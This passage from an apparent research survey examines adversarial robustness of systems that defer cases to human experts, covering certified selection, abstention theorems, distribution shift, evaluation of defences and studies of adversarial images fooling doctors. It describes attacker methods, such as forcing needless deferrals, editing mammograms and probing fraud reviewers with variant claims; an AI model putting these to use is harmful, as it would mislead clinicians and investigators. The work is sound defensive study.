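|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 83.0% | 19.8% | 12.8% | 8.2% |
| 0.20 | 80.6% | 34.2% | 22.6% | 16.0% |
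| 0.30 | 75.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% | 23.8% |
| 0.40 | 71.0% | 60.2% | 47.0% | 34.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.10 lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points, presumably because the images that go to the certified network first are easy ones. The last increase lowers it by 4.8 points. At the highest threshold, about a fifth of the selections that hold at radius 0 are no longer certified at radius 1, and none of the selections are certified at radius 4.

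In a clinic, the dermatologist could replace the certified network, and the certified selection rate would be the share of images that an attacker can't keep from reaching her. Sending her more images takes more of her time but may raise accuracy, whereas accuracy falls when more images go to a certified network.

### What to do without a certificate

Smoothed classifiers may abstain when the votes are too close to certify an answer at the chosen confidence level. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to protect private data, reports these abstentions in its certification experiment because hiding them would overstate the guarantee. In its tests of privacy attacks, the model must always return a label, so that an attack can't fail only because the model abstained.

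A deferral system could hand every uncertified case to a doctor, but this would make flooding easier. Image 3 in the linear example has a certified radius of 11.4 levels, so an attacker would normally need a change of more than 11 levels to make the system defer it. If the clinic defers every image whose radius is below eight, a change of 3.4 levels is enough. Image 4 would also go to the doctor even without an attack, although the predictor is right about it.

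### The trade-off theorem

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that such costs are unavoidable for a classifier that simply abstains. They consider two classes, a fixed boundary between them, and a region of inputs on which the classifier gives no answer. Two errors measure its performance:

- nominal error: the share of clean cases that the classifier mislabels or abstains on
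- adversarial error: the share of altered cases that it mislabels without abstaining

Enlarging the region where the system defers raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error, however the region is chosen, provided the added part contains both clean cases that the classifier would have labelled correctly and altered cases that it would have mislabelled. This follows because deferring on the clean cases adds them to the nominal error, while deferring on the altered cases removes them from the adversarial error.

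The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since one error always penalises abstaining and the other never does. It assumes a fixed boundary between the classes, so better training might still reduce both errors. For inputs described by a single number, Al Makdah and colleagues also derive a condition for the best abstention region of a given size: a small extension at any edge must reduce adversarial error by the same amount for each unit of nominal error it adds.

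With deferral, abstaining is not in itself a failure. Suppose the clinic extends the deferred region by 50 images a day, and the predictor is right on 70% of them. Under the nominal error, the 35 images it gets right become new failures. But if the dermatologist's expected cost is 0.225, deferring lowers the expected loss per image from 0.30 to 0.225, so the larger region helps on clean images as well as under attack.

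The trade-off returns once the system defers cases that the predictor handles better. If the predictor is right on 90% of the next 50 images, deferring them raises the expected clean loss per image from 0.10 to 0.225. If attackers alter a share q of these images and the predictor mislabels every altered one, keeping them has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.90q per image. Deferring is then better only when q is above about 14%.

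## Deliberate attack as the worst case of distribution shift

Images can change without an attacker. A clinic may buy a new camera or start treating a different group of patients, and the model then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. A system that withstands attack also withstands some of these shifts, and we can specify exactly which ones.

### One worst case, described in two ways

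To compare two collections of images, match each image in the first with one in the second and note the longest distance between any matched pair. The smallest value that any matching can achieve is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that, for a clean distribution P and a budget γ,

largest average loss over all distributions Q with W∞(Q, P) ≤ γ
= average over x from P of the largest loss for x′ in B(x, γ)

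The right-hand side is the loss under a perfect attack. It is no larger than the left side, because replacing every image with its worst version gives a distribution within distance γ of P. It is also no smaller, because any distribution within that distance consists of images that have each moved by at most γ, and none of these can have a higher loss than the worst version of the original image.

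This proof needs a technical condition that a step-shaped loss can violate. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the same equality for losses that take finitely many values, as the deferral loss does in classification with fixed fees. The equality assumes that each image keeps its true label and its experts' answers when it moves, so it doesn't cover a new dermatologist or a change in how doctors define melanoma.

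If no attack that changes each pixel by at most eight brightness levels can raise a clinic's deferral loss above 0.30, then no camera whose changes stay within that limit can either. The 0.30 must be a proven bound, such as a certificate provides, rather than a loss measured with projected gradient descent.

### Shifts that leave the ball

Ordinary changes in equipment or how it is used can exceed this budget. A camera that makes images 10% brighter raises a pixel at level 200 by 20 levels. If a nurse holds the camera slightly to one side, a pixel at the edge of a dark mole may land on pale skin and change by 100 levels. New patients are a bigger difficulty because their photographs aren't altered versions of the old ones.

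The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Take the linear rejector from earlier, with 784 weights of size 0.02, of which 60% are positive. An attack of eight levels can shift the score gap by 0.49. Brightening every pixel by 20 levels shifts it by only

(20/255) × 784 × 0.02 × (0.6 − 0.4) ≈ 0.25

because most of the contributions cancel. An image with a gap of −0.40 would survive the new camera but not the attack. If 80% of the weights were positive, the same brightening would shift the gap by 0.74 and reverse the decision, and a guarantee for eight levels would have given no warning of it.

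For shifts that are mostly small, *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives a bound that extends beyond the ball:

error rate after the shift ≤ error rate under attacks of size R + μ/R

Here μ is the average distance that images move under the matching that minimises this average. The second term covers images that move further than R, which make up at most μ/R of the total. With R at eight levels, an average move of two levels adds 25 percentage points to the bound, and an average of eight or more makes the bound useless.

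### The three approaches on one example

Suppose a rejector reads a single number from each image and leaves the image to the predictor if the number is above a threshold. Otherwise it defers to a dermatologist. There are five equally common images. The predictor is wrong on two of them, with readings of −20 and −6, and right on the other three, with readings of 4, 10 and 30. The dermatologist is right on all five, and deferring has a cost of 0.125. A shift in the readings affects only the rejector.

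The table compares the average deferral losses of four ways to choose the threshold. The first uses clean images, and the second adds images from a camera that lowers every reading by 12. The third guards against the worst change of up to 8 in each image's reading, which is a pointwise attack. The fourth guards against the worst distribution in which readings change by 8 *on average*, a common choice in distributionally robust training.

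| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | No shift | All fall by 12 | All rise by 12 | Worst move of up to 8 each | Worst average move of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Clean images and the darker camera | −5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Pointwise attack | 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Worst average move | Defer everything | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

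Training on the darker camera gives the lowest loss of the four on that camera but hardly helps against attack. Training against attack keeps the loss to at most 0.10 for every shift inside the ball, but a camera that raises readings by 12 is outside the ball, and the loss there is more than twice that limit.

An average budget allows much more damage because the attacker can divide it unevenly among images. An average move of 8 across five images gives a total of 40, which is exactly enough to move the first four to any of the three thresholds, if reaching a threshold counts as crossing it. The system then keeps both images that the predictor gets wrong and makes two needless consultations. The only rule that withstands this attack is deferring every image, which costs two and a half times as much on clean images.

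Some robust training methods vary how common the images are without altering them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) trains a model to minimise the largest average loss among groups defined in advance. Suppose the two images that the predictor gets wrong form one group and the other three form another. The worst mix of the two groups has a loss of 0.125 under each of the first three thresholds, because the system already defers both images in the first group. This method suits a change in the patient population, provided the clinic has seen every type of patient before.

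### Distributionally robust deferral

Apart from the attack-based defences, which cover only small shifts, there seems to be no published method that trains a deferral rule against a whole set of shifted distributions, though two papers from 2026 come close.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses similar mathematics in the opposite direction. Distributionally robust training gives more weight to cases with a high loss. This method instead builds an "ideal" distribution for the predictor, which gives more weight to cases where its loss is low, and another for the expert. It defers a case when the predictor's distribution gives it little weight relative to the expert's. In one version, the weight is proportional to exp(−expected loss/γ), where γ now controls the strength of the reweighting. With expected losses of 0.30 for the predictor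 and 0.10 for the expert, and γ = 0.1, the ratio of the predictor's weight to the expert's is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 before normalisation. This ratio depends only on the difference between the losses, so the right threshold reproduces the usual comparison of expected losses. Soen and colleagues report that their method performed better than earlier ones when the datasets were corrupted in various ways, but they don't prove a bound for the worst shift.

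*Certify or Refuse* (2026) gives guarantees for systems that either answer a case or escalate it, provided that no type of input becomes more than B times as common as before. If a system wrongly answers 2% of all cases at the old clinic and B is 3, it will wrongly answer at most 6% at the new one. The procedure either certifies both the error rate among the answers and the share of cases answered, or refuses to certify. Escalating every case doesn't count as a success. The assumption allows a large change in the mix of patients but no new kinds of image, whereas the ∞-Wasserstein ball allows new images only if they are close to old ones.

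### When test inputs can be anything

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) puts no limit on how far inputs can differ from the training data. One of its examples is a model trained on lung scans from before 2019, which contain no signs of COVID-19. Another is spammers who get explicit images past a filter by covering part of each one with a large coloured rectangle.

Without abstention, no useful guarantee is possible here. If all the training examples are the same image, the learner has no basis for labelling anything else. Even with good training data, an attacker who finds one image that the classifier gets wrong can fill the test set with copies of it. Abstention does not prevent this if the classifier's rule is fixed in advance and accepts that image. The learner therefore also needs to see the unlabelled test inputs, where 200 copies of one image would look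 suspicious.

The learner starts with n labelled training examples and trains a classifier h. An attacker who knows everything about the learner then takes n fresh test inputs and replaces as many as they like. The learner sees the result and decides which inputs to reject. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these hold:

- the learner accepts and mislabels at most a share ε* of the altered test set
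- its rule would reject at most a share ε* of the original test inputs

where

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the chosen class of classifiers can label in every possible way. The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class labels every input correctly, including the altered ones.

The second guarantee concerns the original inputs because the learner may be right to reject every altered one. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains the equivalent choice for shifted distributions, where the rejection rate on new data exceeds the rate on training-like data by at most the statistical distance between the two distributions. If an attacker replaces 10% of the images, the learner rejects at most a fraction ε* + 0.1 of the altered set.

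The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs still accepted.
2. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and search again.
3. If there is none, stop.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test set, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds. When the search ends, h accepts and misclassifies at most a share ε of the test set. If that share were larger, the true classifier would agree with h on the training examples but disagree with it on too many test inputs, and the search would have continued. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many of the original test inputs, which come from the same distribution.

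These guarantees need a lot of data. For a linear classifier on 784-pixel images, d is 785, and ε* is still about 18% with a million training images and a million test images. At 1,000 images a day, the clinic would need almost three years to collect the test set. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can improve on the general rate √(d/n), except by constant or logarithmic factors. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of cases, errors and needless rejections can't be guaranteed below the order of √η, or around 10% when η is 1%.

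Computation is another obstacle. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, which is intractable even for some simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete, efficient algorithms for classes such as linear classifiers. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends this type of abstention to systems that learn by imitation. But some assumption about the training data seems unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, rejecting an entire test set when it looks wrong is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs. Both are then intractable for linear classifiers.

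### Test inputs and small perturbations

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested Rejectron's unsupervised variant on neural networks under attacks of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10 it reached a robust accuracy of only 14.5%, a measure that counts rejecting an altered image as a success and rejecting an unaltered one as an error. It achieved this at a setting where it rejected nothing, and other settings brought the accuracy close to zero. A large network class is probably too flexible for this algorithm, because it nearly always contains networks that agree on the training images but disagree on many others.

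The TLDR method does not protect against arbitrary inputs. It trains a network to resist perturbations on the labelled training images and the unlabelled test images, using the network's own predictions as labels for the test images. It then rejects any image whose predicted label changes under a perturbation of up to a quarter of the attack budget. In tests of the method, the attacker repeatedly simulates this training to find images that will fool the final network.

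| Method on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% |
| With rejection only | 63.4% |
| With test inputs only (best method) | 54.1% |
| TLDR, with both | 73.9% |

The conference version of *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo et al., 2024) reports 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100.

They also prove that, in theory, a learner that uses the test inputs can tolerate perturbations three times as large if it can also reject inputs. But the learner has to find a classifier that is stable around every test input, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. In practice, the clinic would have to retrain its network for each batch of images.

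The 2023 version of TLDR rejected 20.8% of images under attack. If each rejected image went to a dermatologist with an expected loss of 0.225, the deferral loss would be at most 0.261 + 0.208 × 0.225 ≈ 0.31. Sending every image to the dermatologist would give a loss of only 0.225, if she had time to review them all.

### Honest and hostile inputs in one sequence

Most clinics can't wait for a large batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a learner that has to answer or abstain on each input as it arrives. In each of T rounds, the input is either drawn from a fixed distribution or is anything an attacker chooses. The learner never finds out which, but it sees the true label after each round. Its error is the number of wrong answers in all rounds plus the number of abstentions, counting only abstentions on inputs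 drawn from the distribution.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose a patient is ill if a reading is above some unknown cutoff between 0 and 1, and honest readings are spread evenly over that range. At any point the learner has narrowed the cutoff to some interval. It gives a reading inside that interval the label that is correct for most of the possible cutoffs, so each mistake at least halves the interval. A learner that had to answer every time could keep making mistakes forever, because an attacker can always send a reading from the middle of what remains. But once the interval is shorter than 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, the learner can abstain on everything inside it, and on average at most one honest reading will land there. With a million rounds, the interval becomes that short after at most 20 mistakes.

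Goel and colleagues extended the idea to any class with a finite VC dimension d. Their learner predicts when a mistake would rule out many of the remaining classifiers, and otherwise abstains. It must know the distribution of honest inputs to judge how much uncertainty remains. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that this knowledge matters, because without it the total error must be at least of the order of √T, even for some classes with d = 1. In the proof, the attacker divides the sequence into about √T blocks, only one of which is honest, and makes the blocks look alike. In each round, abstaining has about a 1/√T chance of being needless, and answering has a similar chance of being wrong.

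In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with finite d when the distribution is unknown. In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) then found the best possible rates for that setting. The table leaves out some logarithms and all constants except the 2.

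| Result | Honest distribution | Attacker | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | Reacts to the learner | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | Reacts to the learner | d log T | At most 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | Plans in advance | T^(3/4) | d² T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | Plans in advance | √(dT) | √(dT) |

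With d = 1 and a million rounds, Blanchard and colleagues' bound for a known distribution allows about 48 mistakes. For an unknown distribution, the rate is of the order of 1,000 mistakes and as many needless abstentions. The learner can also accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other.

An attacker who reacts to the learner is harder to handle when the distribution is unknown, and the guarantees so far cover only classes of classifiers with additional structure. For linear classifiers that take p numbers as input, the bound on needless abstentions contains a factor of p⁵. This factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for a 784-pixel image, so the result has no practical use at this scale.

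### When an abstention goes to a fallible expert

A deferral system pays for every referral, including the ones an attacker causes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, come closest to this by charging a fixed cost α for each abstention. Their learner considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses its abstentions to minimise the worst loss that any of them could imply. If an attacker replaces a share q of the test inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss is at most

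α · q + (2d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n

The second term shrinks much faster with more data than Rejectron's bound. For the linear classifier with a million images, it is about 0.033.

The expert's expected cost can take the place of α. If that cost varies, the bound still holds with its highest value. With a dermatologist whose expected cost is 0.225 and 10% of the images replaced, the loss is at most 0.056. But unusual images may be difficult for her too, as the first COVID scans were for radiologists who had never seen the disease. At an expected cost of 0.525, the bound rises to 0.086. If the attacker replaces every image, the bound is 0.56, slightly more than the expected cost of deferring them all.

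The results for sequences change more. An attacker who injects 500,000 of a million inputs could make the learner abstain on nearly all of them without adding to its error as Goel and colleagues define it. At 0.225 per referral, those abstentions would add about 112,500 to the deferral loss, far more than the few dozen mistakes the theorem allows in the simplest case. Goel and colleagues mention a version with costs as a possible extension, but it would need a term that grows with the number of injected inputs, or a limit on how many the attacker can send.

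The feedback also differs. These learners learn from their mistakes, so they need the true label after each answer. Blanchard and colleagues also cover the case where the label stays hidden after an abstention. In a clinic, the label usually stays hidden when the system keeps an image instead of deferring it, so the learner would learn nothing from an error on that image, and an attacker could repeat it.

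The doctor's label can also be wrong. A learner that discards every classifier inconsistent with a label may discard the correct one after a single wrong diagnosis. If the dermatologist is right 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance of at least one wrong label in ten referrals. The learner would have to tolerate some disagreement with the labels, and the guarantees above don't cover that.

An expert's performance can also change while the images stay the same. Mou and colleagues give the deferral rule a record of each expert's recent results so that it can predict a decline from fatigue. They report better decisions on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* addresses experts whose abilities differ from those of anyone in the training data, a case in which existing methods can perform poorly. Neither method assumes an attacker. An attacker who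 could send a tired doctor a series of misleading cases might lower her recorded accuracy, and so steer later patients away from her without altering their images.

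## How far the measured robustness can be trusted

Apart from the certificates, every figure so far for accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find more harmful perturbations. A defence can score well because it resists perturbations or because the search used to test it was too weak.

### Attacks designed for the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the tester designs after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model, for example by its budget. If the defenders then change the defence, the tester has to change the attack too. The paper also recommends running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if none of them succeeds on it, since two attacks that each break 30% of images may together break 60%.

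Suppose the clinic adds a detector that flags images that produce unusual internal activations. The detector may catch nearly all the perturbations in a test where they were made only to fool the classifier. But an attacker who knows about the detector will look for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the activations normal, and the test included none of those.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and found that many missed altered images even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. By 2020, researchers commonly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen published defences whose designers had done so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so running a standard attack program is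 not enough to show that a defence is robust.

### What a robust detector implies

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a way to check a claim about detection without designing an attack. Suppose a detector labels an unaltered image correctly and, for every change of up to eight brightness levels, either labels the result correctly or rejects it. One can turn it into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to four levels:

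1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within four levels for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the unaltered image, which is within four levels. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the unaltered one, so the detector's label for it is correct. For the same reason, a code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

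The search in step 2 is impractical for a neural network, so the procedure isn't a usable defence. But it needs no training data beyond the detector's, and Tramèr argues that lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A claim of 90% accuracy with rejection at eight levels should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of 90% without rejection at four.

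A detector that is robust at one perturbation budget implies a classifier that is equally accurate at half that budget. In a check of 14 published detectors, 12 had claimed results that implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed at least 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with at least 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. Provable results, which no stronger attack can overturn, closely fit the factor of two. The best certified classifier was right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

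The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that withstands perturbations of 4/255 can be turned into a detector that withstands 8/255 by rejecting any image that has another image within 4/255 with a different label. The consistency check by Chen and colleagues is a practical version of this with a smaller radius, and its results are plausible by Tramèr's standard. Their best loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.429, implies a classifier with at least 57% accuracy at 4/255, which is below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best known classifier. Even their striking result on MNIST at 0.4 implies only about 90% accuracy at 0.2, while a known classifier reaches 94% at the larger perturbation of 0.25.

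For a deferral system, the reduction applies only to images that the system keeps when they are unaltered. Suppose a system keeps 900 of 1,000 clean images, and its designers claim that for 95% of those 900, it answers correctly and no change of eight levels can make it keep the image and answer wrongly. This implies a classifier with 95% accuracy on the 900 images under changes of four levels, which would be a reason to doubt the claim. If the system defers the other 100 images under every allowed change, their answers come from an expert who has information the network lacks. Deferral can therefore add robustness that rejection alone cannot, provided the expert withstands the attack.

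### The two deferral studies

Neither SARD nor the one-stage defences depend on a detector, and both studies define their attacks using the scores of the system under attack, so the tests are adaptive in a basic sense. However, both studies train and test their defences with projected gradient descent.

| | Two-stage study | One-stage study |
|---|---|---|
| Networks for images | ResNet-4, object detectors | ResNet-4, ResNet-18 |
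| Runs | 4 | 3 |
| Black-box or stronger attacks in the results | None | None |
| Share of cases deferred | Not reported | Not reported |

The step size may have made the search weaker than it looks. In the two-stage study, Montreuil and colleagues list 40 steps for CIFAR-100, each one fortieth of the budget, and the settings for the other two tasks follow the same pattern. A pixel that starts at its clean value can reach its limit only if all 40 steps move it in the same direction. If ten steps move it the other way, it ends up only halfway to the limit, since (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5. Larger steps would let the search correct an early wrong move and still use the whole budget, and several random starting points would also help.

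Counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack could lower SARD's result too. On CIFAR-100, SARD's clean accuracy is 67.0%. The untargeted attack lowers it by 17.2 points, and the four targeted attacks lower it by 2.2 to 4.9 points each. The combined accuracy would be 49.8% if the targeted attacks break only images that the untargeted attack also breaks, and 35.9% if each attack breaks different images.

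In the one-stage study, the results for random targets are a poor guide to what an attacker who chooses the target could do. The defended CIFAR-10 system has 13 possible outcomes, and random targets lower its accuracy by 6.9 points, from 75.6% to 68.67%. If an attacker could force exactly one harmful outcome on each image the system normally gets right, a random target would be that outcome one time in 13. Accuracy would then fall by 75.6/13 = 5.8 points, less than the measured loss. So the reported 68.67% doesn't rule out that an attacker who tries all 13 outcomes could make the system get every image wrong.

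The same reasoning is more reassuring for DermaMNIST. Random targets cost the defended system 1.15 points there, so trying all ten outcomes on each image could cost at most about 11.5, barely more than the 10.7 that the untargeted attack costs. (Both estimates ignore images that an attack happens to correct, and a better search could still do more damage.)

Chance variation between runs matters less. Where the studies give a spread for their image results, it is about two points or less, while the defences gain at least 24 points under the untargeted attack. The DermaMNIST table gives no spread. The small networks are a bigger limitation, because a ResNet-4 is a very shallow version of a standard image network, and a larger network might gain more or less from the same defence.

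The evidence also comes from a single group. Montreuil, Carlier, Ng and Ooi co-wrote both papers. In the May 2026 version of the one-stage paper, they describe their own two-stage study as the only earlier work on robustness in learning to defer that they know of, so they knew of no outside replication at that point. The group has published its scripts for the two-stage experiments, so another team could start by rerunning the same trained systems with stronger attacks.

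### Experts who never see the altered image

In both studies, the experts give the same answers as they would for the unaltered input. The simulated experts for CIFAR-100 and DermaMNIST never process an image. On the other tasks, the experts are neural networks, which an attacker could fool in much the same way as the predictor. In the object-detection experiment, the rejector and both experts use the same type of small network, MobileNet, so a perturbation made for the rejector might well disrupt the experts too.

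Part of the CIFAR-10 result probably depends on this assumption. Estimated in the same way as for DermaMNIST, the defended system's average consultation fee under the untargeted attack is about 0.04. The fee for each consultation is between 0.05 and 0.10, so the system probably deferred at least a third of the images. All of these went to networks that were assumed to see clean copies. The 52% accuracy would be lower if those networks had received the altered images and the attacker had taken the networks into account.

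When a system defers to a larger model, as language model routers do, that model normally reads the same altered input. A human expert also reads the altered input, but people don't respond to perturbations the way networks do.

### How far small perturbations sway people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked 38 people to sort pictures into two classes, such as cats and dogs. Each picture appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. They computed the perturbations on ten networks, some of which first blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels.

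People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation flipped upside down, so poorer image quality alone doesn't explain the mistakes. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate when the perturbation was the right way up. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an airplane, and more than half the time they chose the one the perturbation favoured. Without a time limit, the perturbations generally didn't change what people saw.

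Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used changes of 2 to 16 levels. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people compared two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The class could be unrelated to the picture, as when people chose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

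In one experiment with changes of two levels, people chose the version perturbed towards the class 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The human bias grew with the size of the change and averaged about four to six percentage points over all sizes. Yet people made few errors when they classified a single picture, even with changes of 16 levels. In a separate test with changes of 32 levels and no time limit, people confused cats and dogs on 13.5% of pictures, compared with 8.9% when the perturbation was flipped. Veerabadran and colleagues think part of that difference may arise because the perturbation hides useful detail.

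At the eight levels used in the deferral studies, a person with time to look will usually recognise what an image shows. But the people tested were ordinary people looking at familiar things. A doctor deciding between melanoma and mole on a borderline image may be more like the people comparing omelettes, because the image doesn't settle the question. If the same bias applied, a shift of five percentage points would change about five answers in every 100 evenly balanced cases.

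Attackers may be able to do better by computing perturbations on networks trained to resist attack. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small perturbations made this way strongly disrupted people's judgements when they chose among nine categories. If hardening a deferral system's predictor and rejector leaves the attacker with only changes that look meaningful, those changes may be more likely to mislead the expert as well.

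Adversarially robust networks are still poor predictors of what people see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four robust models with 60 participants, using images designed to make the models disagree. None of the models matched people's answers better than chance, although people's answers were highly predictable from those of other participants.

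Earlier work was also divided. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could predict how a machine would label many kinds of fooling image, and suggested that people might help defend against such attacks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers.

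### Mammograms with tumours added or removed

An attacker who wants to mislead a doctor doesn't have to keep every pixel within eight levels of its original value. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from others. A diagnostic model that had classified 363 of the original test images correctly misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer worked especially well, turning 42 of 44 correct positive results into negative ones.

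Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and this didn't seem to depend on their years of experience. They averaged 7 to 19 seconds per image, at least a hundred times as long as the participants in the brief-viewing experiment. The two slowest readers were not the most accurate.

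The five participants then studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them. On a new set of images, two participants recognised significantly more fakes than before, but the share recognised by the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%. One of the two who improved also recognised fewer real images, 49% compared with 65% before. The average share of fakes recognised across all five rose only from 46% to 49%.

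Even the best reader would raise many false alarms where tampering is rare. This reader initially recognised 71% of fakes and 94% of real images. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 images were altered, the reader would catch about 14 fakes and wrongly question about 59 real images.

The radiologists didn't make diagnoses, so the study doesn't show how often they would have missed a cancer. But if the generator has removed a tumour, a doctor who accepts the image as real has little reason to suspect cancer. Such a change can also far exceed the perturbation budget used in the deferral studies, which don't claim that their defences cover it.

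### When a human expert is a safeguard

Zhou and colleagues suggest that an expert may easily catch an attack that uses barely visible noise, because the model's wrong answer contradicts what the image plainly shows. A dermatologist who sees an obvious melanoma labelled as a harmless mole, for example, has reason to distrust the label. But this helps only if the system defers the image to her. If the attack makes the system keep the image and misclassify it, she can't correct the error, however reliable she is.

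The table gives a rough assessment for the clinic, assuming in the last three rows that the case has reached a doctor.

| Situation | Is the doctor a safeguard? |
|---|---|
| The system keeps the case | No, because no doctor looks |
| Slight noise on a clear image, with time to look | Usually |
| Slight noise on a borderline image | Less certain |
| A lesion added to or removed from the image | Not on the image alone |

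Other information can help in the last two situations. Zhou and colleagues note that a radiologist can compare an image with earlier scans and the patient's history, which may reveal that someone has replaced it. In the clinic, the dermatologist could examine the patient's skin, which no change to the file would affect. A remote reviewer who has only the submitted photograph can't make either check.

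A flood of needless deferrals can also do harm by leaving reviewers less time for each case, even if it doesn't mislead them directly. The experiments with very brief viewing show that time pressure can make people more susceptible, but doctors take much longer than 70 milliseconds to decide, so we can't use these results to estimate how much harm a busy day would do.

### What an attacker would need

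In a clinic, an attacker must first be able to change the image. A hacker or malware might do this on the hospital's network, or a dishonest doctor could do it before submitting the file. Zhou and colleagues list insurance fraud and favourable results in clinical trials among the possible motives. The attacker must also be able to compute a useful change. The gradient attacks in the deferral studies use the system's internal parameters, which an outsider would rarely have. Generators like those in the mammogram study may need less access to the system, since Zhou and colleagues believe attackers could train them on mammograms from elsewhere.

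The two-stage study assumes that only the rejector reads the altered image, which is hard to reconcile with most of these routes. If the attacker changes the file when it is submitted, the predictor and the doctors receive the altered version too. Changing only the rejector's copy would require access to the system's internal data flow, and an attacker with that much access might instead overwrite the scores or the name of the chosen agent, which robust training would not prevent. The assumption is more realistic when the predictor uses different data from the rejector, or when the expert examines the patient in person.

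When a team reviews insurance claims or payments for fraud, the applicant supplies the input, so an attacker doesn't need to break in. Applicants normally don't see any scores, but the response time may reveal who handled a claim, since one approved in seconds probably stayed with the model and one that takes three days probably went to an investigator. A fraudster could submit many claims with small differences to learn which details avoid review. However, each attempt uses up money or an identity, and repeated attempts leave a record.

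As with the house-price records, a small numerical budget means little here. A fraudster can easily change the amount of a claim or the description of the damage, but not the age of an account. The change doesn't have to be imperceptible, because the investigator never sees a "clean" version to compare it with. False details that make the claim look ordinary may mislead the investigator just as they mislead the model, but unlike the model, the investigator can call the repair shop or ask for the original receipt.

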